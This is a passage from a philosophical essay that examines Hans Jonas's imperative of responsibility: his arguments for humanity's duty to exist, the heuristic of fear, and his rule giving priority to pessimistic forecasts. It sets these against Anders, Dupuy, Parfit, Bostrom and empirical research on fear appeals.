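Jonas avoided both problems by denying that people owe this duty to future individuals. He held that they owe it to the "idea of Man", meaning what a human being is in any generation or place. He claimed that this idea, by its nature, ought to have living examples. The argument resembles the ontological proof, which infers God's existence from the concept of God. Jonas knew this, but he was claiming only that human beings *ought* to exist, which leaves it to people to ensure that they do.

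Most ideas impose no duty to ensure that examples of them exist. There is an idea of the medieval knight, but nobody thinks the world must always contain knights. So Jonas had to explain what is special about human beings, and he went back to his philosophy of biology to do it.

### From metabolism to obligation

Jonas saw metabolism as the key to what life is. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, a plant or an animal has to keep replacing its matter or it dies. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, describes the organism in Jonas's account as having a fragile identity, always on the edge of non-being. Things can therefore go well or badly for an organism, but not for a stone.

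Jonas inferred that organisms have purposes, even where no mind plans anything. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, recounts Jonas's example of a cat that lies in wait for a mouse so that it can pounce, kill it and satisfy its hunger. The cat need not picture the meal beforehand. A feeling that corresponds to a lack in its metabolism drives it on. Unlike a clock, whose purpose belongs to the clockmaker, the cat has a purpose of its own.

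Purposes give rise to values, at least in a modest sense. A hammer that bends is a bad hammer, whatever the speaker's tastes, and in the same way food is good for a cat and poison is bad for it. Jonas concluded that nature contains values because it contains purposes. But this shows only that things are good relative to some purpose, and the purpose itself may be wicked, as when a sharp knife is good for murder.

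Jonas's argument depends on his next claim, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, whatever one thinks of particular purposes. He treated this as an axiom but offered some support for it. He argued that someone who rejects it, perhaps by recommending nirvana as a release from all striving, makes that release a purpose and so affirms what he meant to deny. This is a weak argument. A patient may take medicine so that he will no longer need any, without believing that taking medicine is good in itself. The argument also fails against someone who is indifferent to purposes and doesn't seek release from them.

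Jonas continued that anything good in itself ought to exist, because that is what "good in itself" means. This "ought" becomes an obligation to act only when the good thing comes within somebody's power. Technology has brought humanity's existence within human power, so people must preserve it. Tiarsmith illustrates the difference with a comet. If a comet destroyed humanity without warning, then on Jonas's view humanity still ought to have gone on, but nobody would have failed in a duty. If astronomers saw the comet coming a century ahead, people would have a duty to try to save humanity.

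The same reasoning applies to far more than human beings. If having purposes is enough to give a living thing a claim on anyone who could kill it, then even a tapeworm has one. Jonas welcomed part of this result, and wrote that people must stop killing the great whales even if this requires some sacrifice. But he also ranked living things by the freedom their purposes involve, and put human beings at the top because they can choose their own purposes.

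The ranking explains why a person matters more than a tapeworm, but Jonas's case for preferring people rests almost entirely on it, since metabolism alone gives no reason to prefer them. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, summarises the foundation of the theory as nature's "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life. Few biologists would grant nature any such tendency, and Jonas inferred it by reasoning back from the fact that evolution produced humans. Human beings are also by far the greatest danger to other living things, so if living nature is what matters, perhaps they should cease to exist. To resist that conclusion, Jonas needed something valuable that only people bring into the world.

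### The newborn child

Jonas based humanity's duty to continue existing on responsibility. *Hans Jonas' Reversion of the Responsibility Concept* explains how he reversed the usual idea of responsibility. In older theories, people had to answer to someone more powerful, such as God or a sovereign. Jonas held that the powerful must answer to whoever is vulnerable to them, and that their responsibility grows with their power.

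Jonas's model of a fact that carries an obligation with it was a newborn baby, which cannot survive alone. He thought that anyone who sees the baby knows at once, without deducing it from a principle, that somebody must look after it. He admitted that people can ignore this obligation, but thought they cannot honestly deny it. Parents were one of his two paradigms of responsibility. The other was the statesman, who also looks after people who depend on him and whose lives will continue after he leaves office.

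Jonas's example of the newborn is persuasive about the care owed to babies, though a sceptic could say that people see this duty because they already believe the helpless deserve care. The example also concerns a baby who already exists. Parents owe their child care once it is born, but, as Jonas recognised, it does not follow that they have a duty to have children. The example is therefore a better guide to how people should treat the next generation than to whether there should be one.

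Jonas tried to close this gap in a later lecture, which Tiarsmith counts as his third attempt to justify the imperative. He said that human beings are the only creatures known to be capable of responsibility, and that people intuitively recognise this capacity as a value higher than any that nature had contained before. They must therefore ensure that beings with this capacity continue to exist. He conceded that this was not strictly a proof.

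Jonas's earliest attempt was an essay on economics, in which he argued that economic life depends on reproduction as well as on need, so economists already have a standard that forbids destroying its future. Tiarsmith answers that twenty shipwrecked men could divide up an island and trade with one another with no prospect of children.

### What "genuine" adds

In the preface to the 1979 book, which Theis quotes, Jonas wrote that ethics must protect the integrity of the human essence as well as physical survival. He never fully defined that essence, but the capacity for responsibility is its clearest ingredient. Jonas worried that later people might be content with a life that present people would find degraded. If their rulers had drugged or bred them into contentment, they would not complain, and an ethics based only on complaints would give no grounds for objection. Jonas thought their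 silence would be the gravest charge against whoever had made them like that. He said the present generation's task is less to protect later people's happiness than to protect their ability to live up to their own duties as human beings.

On this reading, a population of cheerful creatures who never deliberated would not count as a continuation of humanity in the required sense. It is much less clear that people who lived for three hundred years, or whose parents had chosen their genes, would fail the test, provided they could still answer for what they did. Jonas was suspicious of such changes, but he would need further arguments against them. The test also has to apply to humanity as a whole, because it would exclude newborns if applied to individuals.

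### Objections and repairs

David Hume complained in 1740 that moralists pass from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining how. Jonas replied that the ban on this step assumes a nature without values. Physicists leave value out of their descriptions of nature, so they don't find any there. If living things have purposes of their own, those descriptions are incomplete and the ban loses its basis.

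Tiarsmith, drawing on the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, thinks the reply misses the point. Nature contains the purposes of murderers as well as those of nurses, and its being full of purposes gives no basis for preferring one to another. The ability to choose purposes is necessary for both good and evil actions, so he suggests that it may have only instrumental value. That suggestion goes too far, because many people value freedom for its own sake while knowing that others will misuse it, and Jonas could do the same. But he would then be assuming the value of purpose instead of deriving it from biology.

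Bertrand Guillaume makes a similar criticism. He argues that Jonas's reasoning is normative throughout, rather than slipping from facts to values by accident, and so risks tautology. When Jonas says that an organism affirms its existence by feeding itself, he is already treating that existence as a good. A chemist could describe the same process without calling it an affirmation, and a reader who preferred the chemist's description would have no reason to change his mind.

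Other critics suspect that the argument depends on religion. In 1972 Jonas said that ethics could no longer call on religion, although he doubted whether people could restrain their enormous powers without some sense of the sacred. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he meant to rely on metaphysics alone, but he admitted, in a passage that Theis quotes, that a duty towards what does not yet exist is hard to justify, and perhaps impossible without religion. Theis considers the argument's foundation implicitly theological and traces it to a 1961 essay in which Jonas described human beings as mortal trustees of a divine cause.

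An idea may have a religious origin and still be true. Atheists can feel awe at the existence of conscious life, and may want to protect it for that reason. But without God, it is hard to explain why the duty should be unconditional. Jonas insisted that humanity ought to go on even with "a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", and even if immorality outweighed morality. In a footnote he remarked that the biblical God had come to accept this view after the Flood. Someone who does not believe in that God may reasonably ask how much unhappiness Jonas had in mind.

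Tiarsmith tries to defend the conclusion without relying on the biology. He argues that anyone who regards a moral principle as objectively binding cannot be neutral about whether anybody will be left to follow it. He concludes that every such principle carries a duty to preserve the conditions for its existence, including human beings. But a rule that jailers must feed their prisoners binds all jailers, and nobody thinks it requires that there always be prisoners. Tiarsmith would have to show that the existence of moral agents is itself good, which is roughly what Jonas said in his late lecture.

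Tiarsmith rejects the lecture because an intuition, like a preference, is no reason for people who do not share it. That standard would rule out most ethical theories, since the belief that suffering is bad also rests on something like an intuition. The late argument is the least ambitious of Jonas's three and probably the most believable. It relies on readers agreeing that a world with beings who can answer for their actions is better than a world without them. Other philosophers who think extinction would be terrible also start from intuitions, though different ones.

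### Other reasons to fear extinction

In the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, and Schubert and colleagues later found much the same in their survey. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the lesser war could eventually rebuild, but if the last one percent died too, humanity would lose the rest of its history. Parfit wrote that utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and others would regret the loss of the science, art and moral progress that people might have achieved.

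In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. He then used expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, a hundred million.

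This sum counts a life that never begins as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected that way of counting. He thought morality requires people to make others happy but not to create happy people, and he regarded humanity's continuation as a matter of preference.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity should survive because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. People who value a language for its own sake want it to survive, but they need not want as many speakers as possible. Frick also agrees with Narveson that the happiness a person would enjoy is no reason to create that person. His position is close to Jonas's "idea of Man" without the theory of metabolism. He points to human capacities such as reasoning, morality and art, and does not try to derive their value from anything more basic.

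Samuel Scheffler begins with what living people care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler thinks that much of what people do, from cancer research to scholarship, would then seem pointless to them. If he is right, people depend on the existence of later generations far more than they realise. This is partly a psychological prediction, and some people might well go on much as before.

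### A contented last generation

Nuclear war is a poor case for telling these views apart, because anyone who objects to mass killing will condemn it. Suppose instead that everyone alive freely decides to have no children. They have arranged for their care in old age, nobody dies early, and the last of them dies content. Suppose also that their descendants would have had good lives.

Narveson would find nothing wrong with this. A utilitarian who counts possible future happiness would agree with Sidgwick that it would be an enormous crime. It would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, although nobody suffers. Frick would see a strong reason against it, because something of final value would end. Scheffler would doubt the story, since he expects people in that position to lose heart. If they really are content, his argument from their own need for successors would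 barely apply to them, though he could still say that people who love humanity have reason to want it to continue.

Jonas would condemn the decision. He was willing to debate an individual's right to suicide, but he denied that humanity has any such right, as part of his general ban on gambling with its existence. The duty to continue humanity falls on people collectively, so no particular couple would have to have a child. This makes the duty awkward to carry out. A government could help parents with money and housing, but forcing people to have children would attack the freedom that makes human life "genuine".

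If the later generations would instead have led mostly wretched lives, the utilitarian has to reverse his verdict and praise the childless for preventing so much suffering. Frick can say that the misery outweighs the value of survival. If Jonas meant what he said about unhappiness, he would still want humanity to continue. This is the least attractive consequence of his view, because it requires people to have children whose lives they expect to be bad.

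Jonas is in a better position on population size. Suppose humanity could last equally long with ten million people or with ten billion, all of them living well. Those who add up the value of future lives must greatly prefer the larger population, but neither Jonas nor Frick has to. Jonas could also agree with Parfit that the step from 99 percent dead to everyone dead is unlike any other, without estimating how many people might live in the next billion years. If one percent survive in a world that can still support them, they can take responsibility for what comes next.

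## Using fear to find out what matters

Jonas wanted "genuine" human life to continue but never fully defined it. He proposed a way to find out what it includes, which he called the heuristic of fear. He thought people should imagine what a technology might eventually do, notice what they recoil from, and ask what the imagined world has lost. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that Jonas mainly meant "heuristic" in the older Greek sense of discovery, rather than the modern sense, which is often a quick rule that gives up some accuracy for speed.

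### Learning from an imagined loss

Jonas thought it "infinitely easier" to recognise an evil than a good. He said that people notice evils without looking for them and disagree about them less. They often don't notice a good while it lasts; healthy people, for example, seldom think about their health. He concluded that moral philosophers should consult people's fears before their wishes. But he called fear only a "first word" in the search for the good, and admitted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves to be feared.

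Psychologists have found some support for the claim that evils are more noticeable. In *Bad Is Stronger than Good* (2001), Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed research on relationships, learning, memory and emotion, and concluded that bad events usually affect people more than comparable good ones. The claim about disagreement is much less plausible. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Many of the others would have recoiled from a future in which such marriages were ordinary, and their recoil would have revealed a prejudice. So people who discover through fear what they value still have to ask whether they should value it.

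Jonas described two duties. The first is to form an idea of technology's distant effects, for which he hoped scientists would develop a "comparative futurology". The second is to let that idea arouse a fitting fear. Feeling this fear takes effort, because nobody loves or shares a lifetime with people who will live three centuries from now. In 1972 Jonas had written that fear can restrain people when the consequences may affect them personally but fails when the consequences are remote. By 1979 he thought people could educate their feelings until the mere thought of later generations' misfortunes moved them.

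The duty to imagine does not require accurate forecasts. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas reversed the usual practice of casuistry, which applies known ethical principles to difficult cases. Jonas invented cases to find principles that nobody had yet stated. The cases could even come from fiction, and he mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which rulers breed and drug their subjects into contentment. Hardly anyone in the novel suffers, yet most readers find its society repellent, so they must value something besides the absence of suffering. They can learn this even if such a society is unlikely.

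Jonas went further and said that a principle found in this way is certain even though the forecast behind it is not. That is too strong, because an imagined case can mislead by what it leaves out. Readers of *Brave New World*, for example, know only what Huxley chose to tell them.

### A world without newcomers

Jonas's discussion of life extension in his 1972 address illustrates the method, although he wrote it several years before he published the heuristic. He started with the power to slow or stop ageing, which nearly everyone would welcome, and imagined an extreme that he did not expect anyone to reach, where nobody dies and a stable population has no room for births.

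Next Jonas asked what living in that world would be like. Everyone would already know everyone else, more or less, and no newcomer would surprise them. Jonas expected readers to find this dismal, and their reason for doing so reveals a good they had taken for granted. That good is the constant arrival of people to whom the world is new, which Jonas called "natality", a word he borrowed from Hannah Arendt. Adults may gain experience, but they cannot recover a child's first curiosity, and Jonas thought this constant renewal might be what saves humanity from boredom and routine. He also suggested that people may need a fixed limit to their lives as an incentive to make their days count.

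This is a discovery, since few people would have listed births among the things medicine might endanger. But it does not settle whether life extension would be bad. Someone could run the exercise in the other direction, by vividly imagining a parent's death at eighty, and discover how much she values the continued life of a particular person. Both fears reveal something good, and the method gives no way to weigh one against the other.

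The extreme case also exaggerates the effect of a modest extension. In a stable population, the number of births each year is roughly the population divided by the average lifespan. Eight billion people who lived to eighty would have about 100 million children a year. If they lived to three hundred, they would still have about 27 million.

### Fear on behalf of others

Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the fear of violent death, which seizes people whether they want it or not. Jonas wanted "a spiritual sort of fear" that people deliberately cultivate and feel on behalf of others, and that makes them think. Panic usually stops people from thinking. Ferguson gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes her desperate to escape but prevents her from reaching the surface safely.

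*La sabiduría del temor* ("The Wisdom of Fear"; Coronel Tarancón, 2023) makes a related distinction between paranoid fear, which encourages authoritarian politics, and rational fear, which relies on scientific knowledge. The distinction is easiest to apply where scientists agree. Jonas wrote in 1979 that ecologists could not yet give philosophers firm results, so the people he wanted to frighten would often have to fear something uncertain.

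People cannot feel an emotion on command, so a duty to be afraid may seem odd. Ferguson answers that they can at least direct their imagination. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can recall it whenever she approaches the same junction, and she will probably drive more carefully even if she doesn't feel afraid. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay alert. Ferguson reads Jonas as asking citizens to do this for themselves. This reading makes the duty possible to fulfil but also weaker, since a person who honestly tries the exercise and feels nothing has done all she can.

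Ferguson also objects that Jonas never said who should be afraid or how much, and asks whether children must fear a slow apocalypse too. Jonas's theory of responsibility suggests a reply. If responsibility grows with power, the duty to fear should too, and an energy minister's duty is far greater than a child's. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Historians disagree about how far the film affected his policy, but as president he had the power to act on what he felt.

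### Anders's loving fear

Anders had demanded fear much earlier, in "Theses for the Atomic Age", which appeared in English in 1962. There he changed the biblical commandment to love thy neighbour into "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself". He wanted people to be afraid without worrying about ridicule, and to go into the streets rather than into shelters. He called this a loving fear because it was for the generations to come. It closely resembles the unselfish fear that Jonas described in 1979.

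But Anders and Jonas used fear differently. Anders already knew what was at stake and wanted people to feel it, so he did not need fear to discover values. They also disagreed about the bomb. Dinneen reports that Jonas believed ordinary fear for one's own life could largely prevent a nuclear war, and that he thought deliberately cultivated fear was necessary for gradual disasters such as pollution and resource depletion. Anders thought people lacked even the ordinary fear.

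Grelz has looked for evidence that Anders influenced Jonas. In *Philosophical Essays* (1974), Jonas recommended "healthy fear of our own 'Promethean' power" as a principle for making decisions, which sounds like Anders. According to Grelz, documents in the Jonas archive at the University of Konstanz show that Jonas wrote to Anders before the book appeared and apologised for coming too close to his arguments. Anders replied warmly that there was still much to say about technology and responsibility. After reading the book, Anders, who was ten months older than Jonas, said he was proud of him as a son is proud of his father.

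The letters make it likely that Jonas knew Anders's arguments and felt uneasy about the resemblance, but they are weaker evidence of what he took from Anders. Grelz's reference for the exchange lists only two letters from Anders, dated January and August 1974, so the apology may be known only through Anders's side of the correspondence. Prometheus was also a very common symbol of technology. Jonas may well have owed Anders the general idea that fear could be a duty, but the account of how fear reveals values seems to be Jonas's own.

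### Warnings meant to come false

Anyone who frightens people to prevent a disaster hopes to turn out wrong. Jonas thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not gone so badly. "To have been wrong may be their merit", he wrote. The review of his book *technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, concludes that critics who call such predictions one-sided miss their practical purpose. An early case is the biblical prophet Jonah (Jonas in German), who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. He was furious when the inhabitants repented and God spared the city.

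Anders preferred Noah, and retold his story in the early 1960s in "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Mourned Future"). Noah has warned his neighbours many times without effect, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to someone who has lost a close relative. When a curious crowd asks who has died, he answers that many people have, and that they are the dead. They ask when it happened, and he says tomorrow. He explains that the flood will have killed everyone by the day after tomorrow, and that he is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that what Noah said will not come true.

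Anders's Noah gets people to look back on the flood as though it had already happened, and this moves at least one of them after forecasts had failed to. The ark would not stop the flood, but it would make the mourning false by saving people who would otherwise have died. Anders's readers were worse off in one respect. No ark could save humanity from an all-out nuclear war, so they had to prevent the war itself.

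The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed the story into a theory he called "enlightened doomsaying", which he set out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), later translated as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. He argues that people know about coming disasters but do not believe in them. As long as a catastrophe is one possible future among several, they expect one of the others. He therefore recommends that they regard the future as fixed, with the catastrophe already in it, and act accordingly.

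Dupuy took his model from French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners tried to agree with employers and unions on a picture of the future that was attractive and credible enough for people to act on it and so bring it about. Dupuy wanted a picture repellent and credible enough for people to act against it, but his version has a logical flaw. If a nuclear war in 2060 really is fixed, trying to prevent it is pointless. If people believe the forecast and so prevent the war, then the war was never fixed and they believed something false. People who see this in advance have no reason to accept the forecast.

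Dupuy knew about this difficulty. He answered that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, with the catastrophe carrying only a slight weight, because an accident always remains possible. He was thinking of nuclear deterrence. If threats worked perfectly, nobody would expect them to be carried out and they would stop frightening people, so the chance of an accident sustains the fear. Dupuy denies that this weight is an ordinary probability, but it is hard to see what else it could be. If it is one, he has returned to the open future that he wanted people to stop believing in.

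A conditional warning avoids the puzzle. "There will be a war unless governments change course" can be true even if they change course and no war comes. Dupuy would object that people focus on the "unless" and relax. Perhaps they do, and psychologists could test this, but people's complacency is not a reason to believe that the war is fated.

### Where fear misleads

Fear is a poor guide to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance and $10 for a 99 percent chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18. The questions were hypothetical, but people who imagined the shock seem to have given little weight to how likely it was.

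Fear of an improbable disaster can reveal a value as well as fear of a probable one, so probability matters only once somebody has to decide what to do. Jonas needed a separate rule for such decisions, which gives a credible forecast of disaster priority over a hopeful one when everything is at stake.

Fears also conflict in practice. Ferguson notes that Jonas influenced the German Greens, a party with roots in the protests against nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 while it was still burning coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. People who vividly imagine a reactor accident and those who vividly imagine a much hotter planet can both claim to follow Jonas, but they will disagree about whether to close reactors.

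Repeated alarms can lose their effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people where the proportion of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. About three in four tornado warnings were false alarms at the time. Tornadoes are frequent enough for residents to learn whether warnings are reliable. Nobody can learn this about warnings of human extinction, so people may judge a new one by old warnings on different subjects.

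Jonas's defence of alarmists, that their error can be a merit, applies only if their alarm helped to prevent the disaster. It hardly covers the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come, largely because farmers adopted more productive wheat and rice, a change that had begun before the book appeared.

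The ozone layer is a better case for Jonas. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it, and Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated a world in which they had not. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Such evidence can distinguish an averted disaster from a false alarm if scientists understand the process well enough to model it. To avoid counting every failed forecast as a success, people who issue warnings can say in advance what they expect to happen, by when, and what would show that they were wrong.

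### Frightening other people

Jonas wanted to use fear both to discover values and to motivate people, although either can be done without the other. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, emphasises fear's role in giving people an emotional motive for acting responsibly. Jonas thought that even a perfect proof of a duty would leave people unmoved without an "arc of sentiment" to connect it with their will. He left the public use of fear to politicians, and even considered whether they might one day have to deceive people.

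Researchers have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. The average person who received a frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61 percent of those who did not. Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen reported correlations of only 0.11 to 0.15 between the strength of an appeal and people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

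Frightening messages work better when they also tell people what they can do. In the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the effect was roughly twice as large for messages that assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would help. Messages that asked for a single act, such as a medical test, worked better than those that asked for repeated effort. Aristotle had already observed that frightened people need some hope of rescue, a remark Coronel Tarancón quotes at the start of his article. When Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted her listeners to panic, she also told them to act as if their house were on fire. People in a burning house usually know how to escape, but Jonas was asking whole societies to restrain themselves for centuries, and no individual would see much result.

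The evidence on climate change is closer to his concerns, but mixed. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, found that dire messages about global warming made people more sceptical if they strongly believed that the world is just. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested eleven approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Bleak messages increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, an exercise in keeping with Jonas's ethics, increased support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6 percent. None of the approaches made participants do more of a tedious task that the researchers rewarded by planting trees.

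Defenders of fear can reply that hope does no better. Coronel Tarancón cites research by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016), who found no evidence that reporting progress in cutting carbon emissions effectively motivated people. He adds that fear can teach something hope cannot, because hopeful people tend to carry their present idea of themselves into the future, whereas a threat makes them reconsider it. Poor results from public campaigns do not refute this claim, because it is about what fear helps people discover.

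Jonas admitted that his emphasis on fear was one-sided and justified it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is most likely to commit. He thought industrial societies in 1979 were far too hopeful about technology. By the same advice, people who were already frightened and had given up should lean towards hope.

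## Giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one

A government that must allow or forbid a technology has to decide which forecasts to act on. Jonas admitted that his system was weakest on this point. People seldom give up a near and certain benefit to avoid a remote and merely possible harm. Because forecasts of remote effects are so uncertain, anyone with an interest in a project can pick the most favourable one, or dismiss them all on the grounds that nobody knows enough and there will be time to act later.

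In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas (1979) proposed a rule for handling this uncertainty, which is that people should give more credit to prophecies of doom than to optimistic ones. The rule covers only matters with "apocalyptic potential", in which humanity's existence or essence is at stake. It concerns which forecast to act on, so it can be sound even if pessimists are usually wrong.

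### Three reasons for acting on the worse forecast

Jonas compared an untested venture to a shot at a target, which an archer can hit in one way and miss in countless ways. People can tolerate many misses in small matters, few in large ones, and none where a miss would be irreversible and affect the whole human enterprise. Errors in evolution are innumerable, he argued, but each is tiny and none puts everything at risk, so natural selection has time to pick out the rare successes. Modern technology compresses those small steps into a few enormous ones and leaves people less time to correct mistakes.

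Jonas's comparison with evolution is less helpful than it looks. Most failed inventions don't work, so a high chance of failure is not a high chance of disaster. Individual species have also fared far worse in evolution than Jonas suggested. Biologists commonly estimate that more than 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct. Life went on because other species replaced them, but that offers little comfort to humanity, which is a single species. Jonas's point about irreversibility still holds, since people can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors.

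Jonas also doubted that people would make corrections while they still had time. They start a technology for some short-term purpose, and each thing they have done then becomes a reason to continue. He wrote that they are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second and every later one. He concluded that they should be most vigilant at the beginning and let serious, well-founded fears prevail over hopes, even equally well-founded ones.

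The history of leaded petrol supports part of this. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health experts soon warned that it would poison people. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. But governments did get rid of it, so "slaves" is an exaggeration.

Being vigilant at the beginning is hard because people cannot foresee the effects of a new technology, although they can still change it easily. Once the effects are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Jonas's rule is one way out, because it lets people act early on a forecast they cannot yet confirm. But people who follow it will sometimes stop a harmless technology and never find out that it was harmless.

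The remaining reason is that people have a great deal to lose. Evolution has given them the capacity to recognise truth, judge values and act freely, so Jonas thought its results could not be too bad. People in utter misery may reasonably gamble everything, because they have little to lose. Those who want to redesign humanity are in a different position, because they rely on the judgement that evolution gave them. If they think human nature is worthless, they discredit that judgement, and if they trust that judgement, they concede that human nature already contains something of great value. Jonas granted that someone could consistently refuse to justify himself and remake people as a kind of game, but he thought nobody would entrust humanity's fate to such a person.

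Jonas's dilemma is easy to resolve. A short-sighted man can judge that his eyesight is poor and grind lenses to correct it, and people can likewise trust their reasoning enough to improve their memory or their resistance to disease. But the argument does support a limit on such improvements. People should not risk damaging their judgement, because they would need it to notice that something had gone wrong.

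Jonas called this inheritance something infinite that can be lost, and concluded that no finite gain could justify risking it. He rejected the charge of pessimism, arguing that the greater pessimists are those who think so little of what exists that they would run any risk to improve it.

### What people may stake when they act

An ethical principle underlies these reasons. Jonas reached it by treating every action as partly a gamble and asking what the gambler may stake. People cannot stake only what belongs to them, because almost everything they do affects someone else. A driver, for example, endangers pedestrians by going to work. Doing nothing does not avoid the problem, since Jonas counted that as an action too. He accepted that everyone who acts incurs some guilt, and he asked only that people not be reckless with what belongs to others, for instance by risking something important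 for a trivial purpose.

Staking *everything* that other people have, above all their lives, is far more serious. Jonas ruled it out for selfish purposes, including saving one's own life. He allowed an exception for statesmen, who may risk a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil but never to win a supreme good, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. Britain's decision to go on fighting Germany in the summer of 1940 might qualify, but a war to found a glorious empire would not.

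Jonas denied that the great ventures of technology qualify as attempts to avert the greatest evil. He said they aim at progress, and that people who gave them up would lose only what goes beyond necessity. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because whether a project counts as improvement or rescue often depends on whose situation one considers. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A new treatment is medical progress, but it also averts about the greatest evil there is for a child with malaria.

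A leader who gambles with a nation knows that humanity will survive if the gamble fails, and can suppose that the citizens would agree to it. Nobody can suppose that future people would agree to their own non-existence or dehumanisation. Jonas would have disregarded even their agreement, because he held that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist and so no right to suicide. He concluded that a government may not use means that could annihilate humanity, even to save its own nation. This also rules out risking extinction for freedom, which Jaspers was willing to do.

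Jonas derived the axiom that people must never stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted from the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books). He illustrated it with a patient, who may choose a promising but dangerous cure for himself, whereas humanity must make do with imperfect palliatives if the cure might kill it.

The appeal to consent proves less than Jonas wanted, since future people have not agreed to go without a technology either. The axiom rests mainly on the duty to continue humanity, which Jonas bases on his metaphysics, so anyone who doubts the metaphysics will doubt that the ban is absolute. They could still accept most of the ban, because on any ordinary view it is wrong to risk eight billion lives without asking anyone.

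### Pascal's wager

Jonas described his rule as the reverse of a step in Descartes, who resolved to treat everything doubtful as false in order to find something certain. Jonas wanted decision-makers to treat a doubtful catastrophe as though it were certain, provided it is possible and of the right kind.

He also called the rule a version of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal compared a life devoted to God with a life devoted to pleasure. If God does not exist, the believer has lost only some brief pleasures, but if God does exist, the believer gains eternal happiness and the pleasure-seeker loses it. Pascal concluded that it is prudent to bet on God even if nobody can prove he exists.

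Jonas objected that Pascal counted earthly life as a small stake. Compared with nothing at all, even a short life is infinitely large, so a person who sacrifices it for an eternity that never comes has also lost something infinite. The mere possibility of eternity cannot justify that sacrifice. The person would have to believe in eternity already, and would then no longer be betting. Jonas thought the objection did not apply to his own rule, because it forbids any choice that might end in nothing. He added that his rule states a duty, whereas Pascal appealed to self-interest.

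This does not answer a better-known objection to Pascal. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. If some other god might punish Christians, the stakes are infinite on both sides and the wager gives no guidance. Neil Manson applied this objection to environmental policy in *The Precautionary Principle, the Catastrophe Argument, and Pascal's Wager* (1999). For almost any technology, someone can imagine one catastrophe that might follow from using it and another that might follow from not using it.

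### Three rules applied to one technology

Jonas never wrote his rule as a formula, but it is easier to assess when compared with two rules from decision theory. Suppose an action *a* may lead to several outcomes *o*, each with a probability *p(o)* and a value *v(o)*.

- Expected value: choose the action with the largest sum of *p(o)* × *v(o)* over all its outcomes.
- Maximin: choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.
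- Priority of the bad prognosis: reject any action that, on a credible forecast, could end humanity or destroy what makes it human. Weigh the remaining actions in the ordinary way.

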